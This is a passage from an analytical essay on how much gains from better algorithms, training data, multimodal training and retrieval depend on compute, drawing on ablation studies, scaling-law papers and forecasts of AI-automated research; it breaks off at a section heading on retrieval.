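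In the experiments, the two "dependent" methods were harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one, as the classification predicts. However, the published numbers for the larger model are not quite consistent, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, and by the paper's definition their gains should therefore be at least 1. Correcting this would strengthen the pattern, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither method showed a large gain at either size. Multi-query attention is also an odd test case because it is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run. In the paper that introduced it, the method made the part of the model that generates text about 12 times faster but did not make training more efficient.

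The results for the "independent" group are more surprising. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one, so their benefit also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction. If the gain kept shrinking, these methods would matter little at the frontier. However, Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, long before the full-size model would have finished learning, so the decline may partly reflect how far each model had got in its training.

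The two classes also leave out the most important case, the Transformer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at low compute (about 10¹⁵ FLOP), and its advantage was much larger at high compute. It seems better to ask how quickly an innovation's gain grows with compute than which class it belongs to.

### Discovering an idea and profiting from it

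Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay based on the same research, went further and wrote that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". The evidence doesn't establish this, because an idea can need a lot of compute to be useful without needing much to discover.

In 2017 the Transformer matched or beat rival systems with much less training compute. By the figures in Sanderson and colleagues' own paper, the standard version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and the large version 2.3 × 10¹⁹, while the rivals had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹. A critic of the essay pointed out that mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention also first appeared at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes one modern chip about an hour and is some ten million times less than a frontier training run used in 2025.

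These examples don't prove that every important idea can be found with little compute. Large single advances are probably the easiest to notice in a small experiment, as the same critic conceded, and the versions now in use may depend heavily on larger experiments. Josephson also reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that what now counts as a small experiment at a leading company can use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

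The disagreement is about how well small runs predict large ones. Suppose a new design is only half as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but gains on it as fast as the Transformer gained on the LSTM. It would match the current design just below 10¹⁸ FLOP and be more than 1,000 times as efficient at 10²⁶. A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁷ would discard it, but one who trained it at several scales up to 10¹⁷ would see the gap closing and might try a larger run. Careful small experiments can therefore reveal an idea that helps only at large scale, provided the trend is clear enough to measure and continues.

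Small training runs have a mixed record of predicting the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the older scaling rule was also extrapolated from small runs, and it was wrong. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, parameters the original team hadn't counted, and a training setting it had kept constant. Better methods could have avoided at least some of the error without larger runs. At 10²⁰ FLOP, though, the error made so little difference that nobody would have noticed it from the results.

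More compute can also make up for less skilful research. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With the compute available then, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, and researchers could hardly miss that advantage. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a good Transformer is only about 8 times as efficient, so poor tuning could easily hide the advantage.

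If compute stops growing, it matters whether important ideas require scale to discover or only to be useful. If they can be discovered with little compute but help only at scale, researchers would keep finding them with little immediate benefit, and capability could jump when compute started growing again. If discovery itself requires scale, researchers wouldn't find the ideas and would have no backlog to use when growth resumed. Either way, experiments need their own chips, which separately limits research.

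### Algorithms that wait for compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a deliberately extreme model to show how far this could go. The usual assumption is

*C* = *A* · *T*

where *C* is a measure of capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. Doubling the quality of the algorithms then always doubles *C*, however much compute there is. In the extreme version,

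*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two quantities. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, and any further improvement has no effect until compute catches up.

| Situation | *A* | *T* | Usual model | Extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the algorithms improve | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only compute grows | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
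| Both grow | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With compute fixed at 10, capability in the extreme model can't exceed 10², or 100. Even if AI systems took over the research and raised *A* to a million, *C* would stay at 100. But if the better algorithms already exist, raising compute from 10 to 100 takes capability from 100 to 10,000.

The two models differ only in the second row. They are identical as long as *A* is no greater than *T*, so if compute has always kept ahead of the algorithms, historical data cannot distinguish them.

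The extreme model also shows how the residual method could go wrong. Suppose researchers discovered excellent algorithms long ago, so that *A* is always far above *T*, and compute then grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000. An analyst who assumes the usual model divides capability by compute, gets 10, 100 and 1,000, and reports that algorithms are improving tenfold at each step. In fact the algorithms haven't changed, and the apparent improvement would stop if compute stopped growing.

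The truth is probably somewhere between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a 20x gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so better algorithms do help when compute is fixed. The dependence on compute they measured is also weaker than in the extreme model. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, whereas in the extreme model it can multiply the contribution of waiting algorithms by 10. Cunningham and colleagues consider the usual model conclusively disproved. For the change from LSTM to Transformer, that seems fair at least about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect at the frontier still rests on the long extrapolation.

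Forethought tried to estimate how much past progress would have remained with compute fixed. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400x with compute growing as it did, and at 155x with the budget held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with fixed compute. Almost all of the 155x gain comes from the change from LSTM to Transformer, so the slower rate doesn't describe a steady flow of inventions that would continue if compute were limited.

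### Would researchers look for different algorithms?

All of this evidence comes from a period when companies expected to train ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. A company planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has little reason to look for the algorithm that works best at 10²⁰. If every company had been limited to 10²⁰, none would have had much reason to look for algorithms suited to 10²⁵, or any way to check that they worked. The known algorithms may therefore work best at large scale because researchers were looking for ones that would. Economists use the term directed technical change for inventors' tendency to concentrate on whatever is most profitable under current conditions.

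If so, a lasting limit on compute would redirect research as well as change how much existing ideas help. Researchers would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The ceiling in the extreme model would then be too low, because it rests on the assumption that every new algorithm depends on compute as much as the old ones.

One figure suggests that there is still plenty of room to improve on modest targets. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. None of this came from replacing the LSTM, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the small ones in the ablations. Part of the difference could come from better data, innovations after 2023, or software that uses chips more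 fully, which shortens training without reducing the FLOP. The figure appears in a footnote without a breakdown, so it only weakly supports the idea that researchers would successfully redirect their work.

The ablations can't settle whether better algorithms help only with more compute, either. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations that had become standard while models were growing, so they couldn't test what researchers would have found under a fixed compute budget. They may have seen few gains at small scale because such gains are rare, or because few people with large resources have looked for them.

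Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, which is a reason to expect less in future. But it also makes the past a poorer guide, because different algorithms may become useful at different scales. Researchers with training runs fixed at 10³² FLOP might be able to exploit many ideas that would have been useless at 10²⁷, but existing measurements don't show how many.

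## Do gains from better data depend on compute?

Gundlach and colleagues didn't compare datasets, but Patel and Han (2026) did in a study for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe (a model's design and training settings) and one public dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web crawl that was filtered much more carefully.

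The models' compute budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is a poor measure for comparing models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7x.

### What the 88% figure measures

Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because additive effects explain 88% of the variance in the scores. The figure comes from fitting

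score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

to a grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, all trained at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The remaining 12% contains both random noise and any interaction between recipe and data. With only one model per combination, nobody can tell the two apart.

An equation like this can fit well even when the drivers interact strongly. Suppose the new recipe alone adds 1 point to a score, the new data alone adds 3, and the two together add 6. The combined gain is 50% larger than the sum of the separate gains, yet the additive equation still explains 95% of the variance.

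The study's yearly figures suggest that the gains from data and recipes are not independent. Newer data improved efficiency by 1.51x a year and newer recipes by 1.24x. Independent gains would multiply to about 44x over the six years, but changing both improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. Once the newer data was in place, the newer recipe seems to have added only about 1.25x over the whole period. The two may be partial substitutes, like some of the improvements in the ablations. Alternatively, the recipe's gain may depend on scale. With better data, a model reaches the same score with a twelfth of the compute, and the recipe may help less at that smaller scale.

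These results don't test whether *data* depends on *compute*, because every model in the grid had the same budget. Testing that would require comparing the gain from data across a wide range of budgets, and Patel and Han suggest larger runs as future work. They suspect that the gain from data shrinks with scale, because a large model can absorb junk that would waste a small model's limited capacity. They also think the main benefit of newer recipes was to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within the chips' memory. That benefit can't show up in runs small enough to work with older recipes. Both points suggest that the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 overstates the importance of data at the frontier, where pre-training uses roughly 50 million times as much compute.

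The result also depends on which tests are used. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the OLMES tests consist of questions in ordinary English.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) had already argued that forecasters should separate data from algorithms instead of calling everything other than compute "algorithmic progress". His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has nearly the same design. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to its data. He describes his evidence as "just vibes" and proposes an experiment much like the one Patel and Han later ran.

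The example is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Apart from this example, Millidge notes that developers have moved from loosely selected web pages to material that closely resembles the tasks they want models to do, including the benchmarks. He compares the effect to coaching a child for an exam, which raises the score a great deal, though the child may know less about everything else.

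*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested BETR, a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps only the highest-ranked ones for training. On ten standard benchmarks, BETR gave an average compute-equivalent gain of 4.7x over unfiltered text. The gain was 10.4x on one science test but only 1.8x on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. On 39 other benchmarks that were not used to select the data, the BETR model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on data from a standard filter.

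A large part of the gain from data is therefore specific to what the data covers. This helps reconcile Millidge with Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the historical gain to algorithms. They measured loss on ordinary text, while Millidge mostly discusses benchmark scores, which data aimed at the benchmarks can improve much more than it improves that loss.

### Where better data comes from

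Better data comes from several sources, which use up different inputs. The table lists those inputs and shows how more training compute would likely affect the value of each source.

| Source | Main inputs | Effect of more training compute on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Raw web text, researchers' time, a little compute | Probably lowers it |
| Synthetic text | Inference compute, human text to work from | May raise it, if the dataset grows too |
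| Distillation | Compute to train and run the larger model | Lowers it beyond a certain budget |
| Paid experts | Money and skilled labour | Unmeasured |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Skilled labour or inference compute | Probably raises it |

**Filtering.** A developer trains a small classifier on examples of good pages, scores billions of pages with it and keeps the best. This takes little compute but discards most of the text. A small training run needs few tokens, so it can use only the best pages. A large run would run out of those pages and have to repeat them. The BETR study found that it was best to keep the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the scaling experiments stopped at about 10²² FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) looked for the same pattern with a different filter and found no clear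 trend after accounting for noise.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which text is scarce. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes for as long as the results kept improving. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than training on the output of any of the five filters. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

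The compute-equivalent gain from a filter can therefore shrink as compute grows and eventually fall below 1, whereas the Transformer's gain grew with compute. Filtering should continue to save compute until that crossover, which may be far off. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project it at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest pre-training runs they cite. However, they extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and the projection covers only loss before post-training.

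**Synthetic text** is training material written by a model, for example by rephrasing web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 training runs. At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse in many subjects, especially with small amounts of data. So natural and synthetic text look like complements, at least with these methods.

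Part of the saving appears only because the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to produce the text. In this case the omitted amount may be modest. Processing or generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. If the model that rewrites the text is as large as the model being trained, processing a third of the training material and rewriting it at the same length would add roughly a fifth to the training compute. That excludes the compute used to train the rewriting model, which matters more if that model would not otherwise have been needed.

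**Distillation.** The omission matters much more here, because training the large "teacher" model can take far more compute than training the small "student". According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a well-known early case, kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training compute, that is a gain of more than 30x for a small loss of quality. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, the first student takes 103 in total, slightly more than the teacher alone. If ten students share the teacher, each takes 13 units, and the gain is about 8x.

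*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer wants only one student and would first have to train the teacher, it gets a better student by using all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation works better when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard to imitate. So distillation mostly spreads the benefit of one large training run over many smaller models. A company short of chips can gain a lot from another developer's teacher, but the industry as a whole still needs the compute to train that teacher.

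**Paid experts and reinforcement-learning environments.** An environment is a practice setting with graded tasks, such as a copy of a shopping site where a model learns to place orders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how companies obtain them. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast's host.) A copied website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write tasks and marking schemes for their own fields, usually on contracts of at least three months. Developers can reuse environments for later models, so their stock grows.

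Software can generate some tasks almost automatically. One public project started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs, used a language model to work out how to install each program, and kept only changes that made a failing test pass without breaking others. That left 21,336 tasks. Another project uses a model to insert bugs into working code, which yields more tasks from the same programs.

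Redwood Research distinguishes between environments that people build by hand and those that AI systems generate. Hand-built environments are like capital, because a company buys more of them with money and labour, and they don't multiply the value of compute as a better algorithm does. Generating environments with AI is closer to another use of compute, so as companies automate this work, this kind of data should become more tightly linked to the supply of chips.

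Environments and training compute are also complements. A model that has already mastered all its tasks learns little from extra compute, and it needs more attempts, and so more compute, to learn from harder tasks. Kourabi and Patel thought in early 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. They expected cheaper Chinese suppliers of environments to speed up the shift towards reinforcement learning if the AI companies had enough chips.

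Spending on data has grown alongside spending on compute, but remains much smaller. Scale AI, which supplies graders and written examples, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. Millidge guesses that spending on data grows 3x to 4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to support this. Even if he is right, similar growth rates wouldn't show that gains from better data depend on compute.

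### How far compute can replace missing text

The supply of human text grows much more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year. Mohri and colleagues cite estimates of all the text on the internet that range from 200 to 500 trillion tokens.

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which one forecast expects by 2030, needs about 580 trillion, more than the entire stock. Good text would run out much sooner. One widely used filtered dataset contains only 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its source. Developers also often train on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

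Repeating the text helps, but earlier work found that the returns start to diminish after about four passes. At four passes, the 10²⁹ run would still need some 145 trillion different tokens, so a developer would have to use much of the text that filters now discard. More compute can therefore extend the supply of training text, both by letting developers repeat text and by making poor text useful.

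Kim and colleagues tested how much unlimited compute could improve models trained on only 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, extra compute soon became useless or harmful. After too many passes over the text, the models memorised it and got worse at predicting new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this by making the penalty on large weights, which discourages memorisation, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling).

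In the limit of infinite compute, the improved recipe did as well as the standard one would have done with 5.17 times as much text. This gain required both better algorithms and more compute, because the standard recipe would not have improved with extra compute alone.

A factor of five is useful, but it covers less than two years of growth if datasets need to grow 2.5x a year. It also takes a lot of compute. Training eight models with 300 million parameters each, with 16 passes over the text, uses nearly 4,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule assigns to 200 million tokens. Distilling such an ensemble into one model kept 83% of the benefit, and could avoid much of the compute needed to run the ensemble later. The factor may be larger for specialised material. In further training on mathematical text, an ensemble with 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion.

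*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also found that ensembling lets the loss keep falling as compute grows on a fixed dataset. However, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best results can require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps, so doubling the number of chips doesn't necessarily halve the training time. These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, so it remains unknown how much compute it would take to make up for a given shortage of text at the frontier.

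### Would a shortage of data stop an acceleration?

Data limits matter most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. In a "software intelligence explosion", better systems would produce better algorithms and data, which would produce still better systems on roughly the same chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow this process but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

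Forethought argues that software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, so an intelligence explosion driven by software wouldn't need an ever larger dataset. It adds that researchers can reuse the same data across many experiments. Forethought still predicts two slowdowns.

Most past improvements in data quality came from extracting what people already knew, by filtering their writing or paying them to demonstrate their skills. Once AI systems surpass the best humans, no such knowledge is left to extract, and the systems have to construct better examples themselves. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking an answer is often easier than solving the problem, and because a system can think for a long time to produce one good demonstration.

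The other slowdown, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", comes from new inventions. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The system could write it, but that would take compute and time.

According to Forethought, these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

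However, this conclusion depends on the assumption that the handicap is equal at each step. If the three steps took 1.5, 2 and 2.67 times as long, each would last 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if examples become harder to construct the further a system gets beyond anything people have written. Forethought's best reply is that data in many areas has already come close to the level of human experts, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But that wouldn't show how much harder it is to construct examples beyond that level.

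A second objection is that the past rate of software progress may be a poor guide to the future rate, because much of it came from human knowledge that AI companies can extract only once. In Patel and Han's experiment, recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24x a year, compared with 1.57x for recipes and data together. On a log scale, progress without better data would have been about half as fast. That matches the upper end of Forethought's estimate, but the experiment was tiny and didn't include synthetic data. Patel and Han warn that if synthetic data adds little, the main driver of pre-training progress will stall, because the gains from selecting from a fixed stock of data are limited. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

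The hardest objection is that current models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than people do to learn a job. If AI systems need a huge number of examples for every job, automating the economy would take years of recording and labelling. Millidge sees the companies' reliance on hand-made examples as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, and this made him expect advanced AI somewhat later.

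Forethought accepts that current models are weak in this respect but expects automated researchers to fix it. The human brain proves that more efficient learning is possible, and learning methods often work far beyond the field they were developed for. The Transformer, for example, was designed for text but also handles sound and images, even though a model trained only on text can't label a photograph. If models learned as efficiently as people, the data would be easy to collect. A thousand people in an occupation could record over 300 years of experience in four months of work. Some companies would refuse to share their records, so Forethought expects most work in competitive industries to be automated within about a year of the explosion, not immediately.

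This reply assumes that the explosion gets far enough to produce the better learning method, so it can't show that AI systems will reach that point with current methods. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, and that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but few records of how a good researcher chooses an experiment or abandons a bad idea. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to record their researchers at work or build environments for most parts of the job, and more chips would only partly speed that up.

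## Do multimodal training, retrieval and tool use draw on the same inputs?

When good text runs short, a developer can train on images and sound, let the model retrieve facts, or give it tools and more time to reason. Forecasters often count these methods as further sources of progress that could continue even if compute or text became scarce. That would be true only if these methods used different inputs and helped large models as much as small ones.

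### Turning images and sound into training data

A Transformer works on sequences of tokens, so developers have to convert photographs into tokens before training one on them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used one network to convert each image into 1,024 tokens and another to convert each second of speech into about 50. They then trained single models on mixtures of text, images, speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules.

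This method turned the team's 600 million images into 614 billion tokens, more than three times the size of its text corpus. But the number of tokens depends on how the images are converted. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each image into 256 patches, which would turn the same 600 million images into only 154 billion tokens. So image tokens can't simply be added to an estimate of how much text is left.

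Image tokens add to training compute because training takes about the same arithmetic per token whatever the token represents. If a developer keeps the model and text the same but adds 30% more tokens as images, training compute rises by about 30%.

### When different kinds of data compete

Text and images also have to share the model's parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that two kinds of data compete if a joint model does worse than two separate models trained on the same number of tokens of each kind. If the joint model does better, there is synergy. In simplified form, they fitted

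*L* = *M* − *S* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss of the joint model, *M* the average loss of the two separate models, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the total number of tokens. *S* is the maximum benefit from synergy, which is constant for each pair. The last two terms represent competition, and they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. A pair can therefore show competition in a small model and synergy in a large one.

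The team used smaller models to predict that speech and text would stop competing at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. When they trained a model at that scale, the two no longer competed. That run would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/60,000 of the compute in a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, so frontier models should have passed this point long ago.

That is good evidence for speech and text, but much weaker evidence for other pairs. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the threshold follows from treating synergy as a constant. The competition terms fall towards zero as scale increases, so any positive value of *S* must eventually exceed them. The equation would therefore predict a threshold even for a pair whose synergy also faded with scale.

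Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on mixtures of images and text and found that loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.049. For GPT-3, which was trained only on text, the exponent was −0.048. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11% in both cases, so multimodal training evidently depends on compute about as much as text training does. Within the mixed models, the reduction was about 13% on image captions and 9% on plain text.

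*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* also compared late fusion, where a separate network processes the images before they reach the language model, with early fusion, where a single network handles image patches and text from the start. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. The paper takes this as a hint that synergy overcomes competition at scale. The evidence is weak because both designs combine images and text, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done with text alone.

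### What images cost and what they add

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much extra compute a model needs to learn from images without getting worse at text. The team trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token) on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from captioned images and web documents containing pictures.

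Suppose a text-only model needs 100 units of compute to reach a given loss on text. The table shows how much compute a mixed model needs to reach the same loss, according to the paper's fit.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute for text | Compute for multimodal data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 |
| 20 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 |
| 30 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 |

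The images save some text training but take more compute than they save. They do even less to relieve a shortage of text, because in the same study the best number of text tokens grows only as about the 0.35 power of the compute spent on text. If that rule holds for every mixture, 10% less compute for text means about 4% fewer text tokens.

Wu and colleagues assumed that each mixture changes the required compute by the same factor at every scale, so their fit can't show whether larger models need proportionally less extra compute.

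Video may do even less harm to a model's language skills. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 520 billion tokens of text and the same amount of video. It predicted web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone. Captioned images made the predictions slightly worse, apparently because captions differ from ordinary prose. But the mixed models processed twice as many tokens, so the result shows that images and video need not damage language skills if the developer roughly doubles the amount of training.

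*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports more interference than Tong and colleagues found, based on 268 training runs with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. It estimates that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens harms the learning of text about as much as removing 50 billion of the text tokens would. Tong and colleagues' network had some separate layers for text and images, which may explain the difference. Separate layers give each kind of data its own parameters, so they reduce competition by making the model bigger.

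Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how much of a shared model's capacity is left for each kind of data. If text makes up a tenth of the training mixture, the model's effective capacity for text equals that of a text-only model with 66% as many parameters. At the same share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for sound. In their equation, sharing the model adds less to the loss as the model grows, but it reduces the effective parameter count by the same fraction at every size. This difference matters when converting the effect of sharing into compute.

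The interference also varies by task. In the same experiments, text helped models understand images but made generating them harder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that language data helps with other kinds of task, while learning to generate images provides little benefit in return. It recommends spending most of the compute on language. A developer who wants a model to read charts therefore faces less interference than one who wants it to draw them as well.

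How much compute goes to images depends on what the developer values. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of a developer who can train on 15 trillion tokens and values text, images and sound equally. Using their equation, they calculate that this developer should use 9.7 trillion text tokens, although 15 trillion are available, and spend the remaining third or so of the budget on images and sound. They warn that the exact numbers would differ with another model design or another way of converting images into tokens.

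Some benefits of multimodal training grow with model size. Wu and colleagues tested their models on text-only puzzles about mazes and maps. Training on images made little difference to the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size, up to the largest they tested. Larger models also learned more from examples. Showing a model three solved problems with images before giving it a similar one added almost nothing to the score at 71 million parameters, 1.8 points at 874 million and 2.4 points at 3 billion. Training on images hardly changed average scores on 16 text benchmarks at any size. On this evidence, it mostly adds particular abilities rather than making a model better at everything.

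Extra compute can make up for a shortage of images less than for a shortage of text, because repeating images helps less. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a third only 23%. Even unlimited repetition is worth no more than one extra pass over new images, or 1.8 for sound. With text, earlier studies found that returns start to diminish only after about four passes. Part of the difference may come from the study's use of mixture-of-experts models, since there is evidence that they also overfit more when text is repeated.

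Tong and colleagues found that, as training grows, learning from images takes far more data than learning from language. Video is abundant, but good captioned images and recorded speech are much scarcer. Multimodal training therefore replaces a shortage of text with a need for several other kinds of data, and it still needs the same chips as text training.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval keeps some knowledge outside the model in a datastore, a searchable collection of documents. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and places them before the question. The language model uses both to answer.

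Building the datastore requires running the embedding model over all the documents once. After that, each question takes a search and some extra inference compute, because the language model has to process the retrieved passages. The language model's parameters don't change, so a company can update the information the system uses by replacing documents.

RETRO, a 2021 system that retrieved text from a datastore of trillions of tokens, could match larger models that had no datastore. In 2024, Shao and colleagues used a trillion-token datastore and varied its size along with model size and the amount of training. Enlarging the datastore reliably improved performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, and retrieval gave better results for the same training budget. A developer could therefore get some improvement from storage and search instead of further training.

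Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured how much pre-training compute retrieval can replace in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained models at five compute budgets and let each model search the datasets its training text came from. The table shows the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain |
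|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3x |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2x |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7x |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2x |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9x |

The gain averages 4.9x but falls steadily after the second budget. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the largest current runs. This is a crude extrapolation from four points, and the rate would probably differ on another test. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, retrieval raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 74.0%. Larger models may learn most of the facts needed for MMLU without learning every minor fact in Wikipedia, so retrieval could keep helping with rare facts long after it stops helping with common ones.

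To check whether the system had simply found the exam questions in its datastore, Fang and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with them. The MMLU gain barely changed, while the gain on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, shrank but remained substantial. Surprisingly, retrieval was worth more on science and technical subjects (6.2x on average) than on the humanities (2.5x). They suggest that the extra passages may help a model process a problem, in addition to supplying facts.

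### Does retrieval help small models more?

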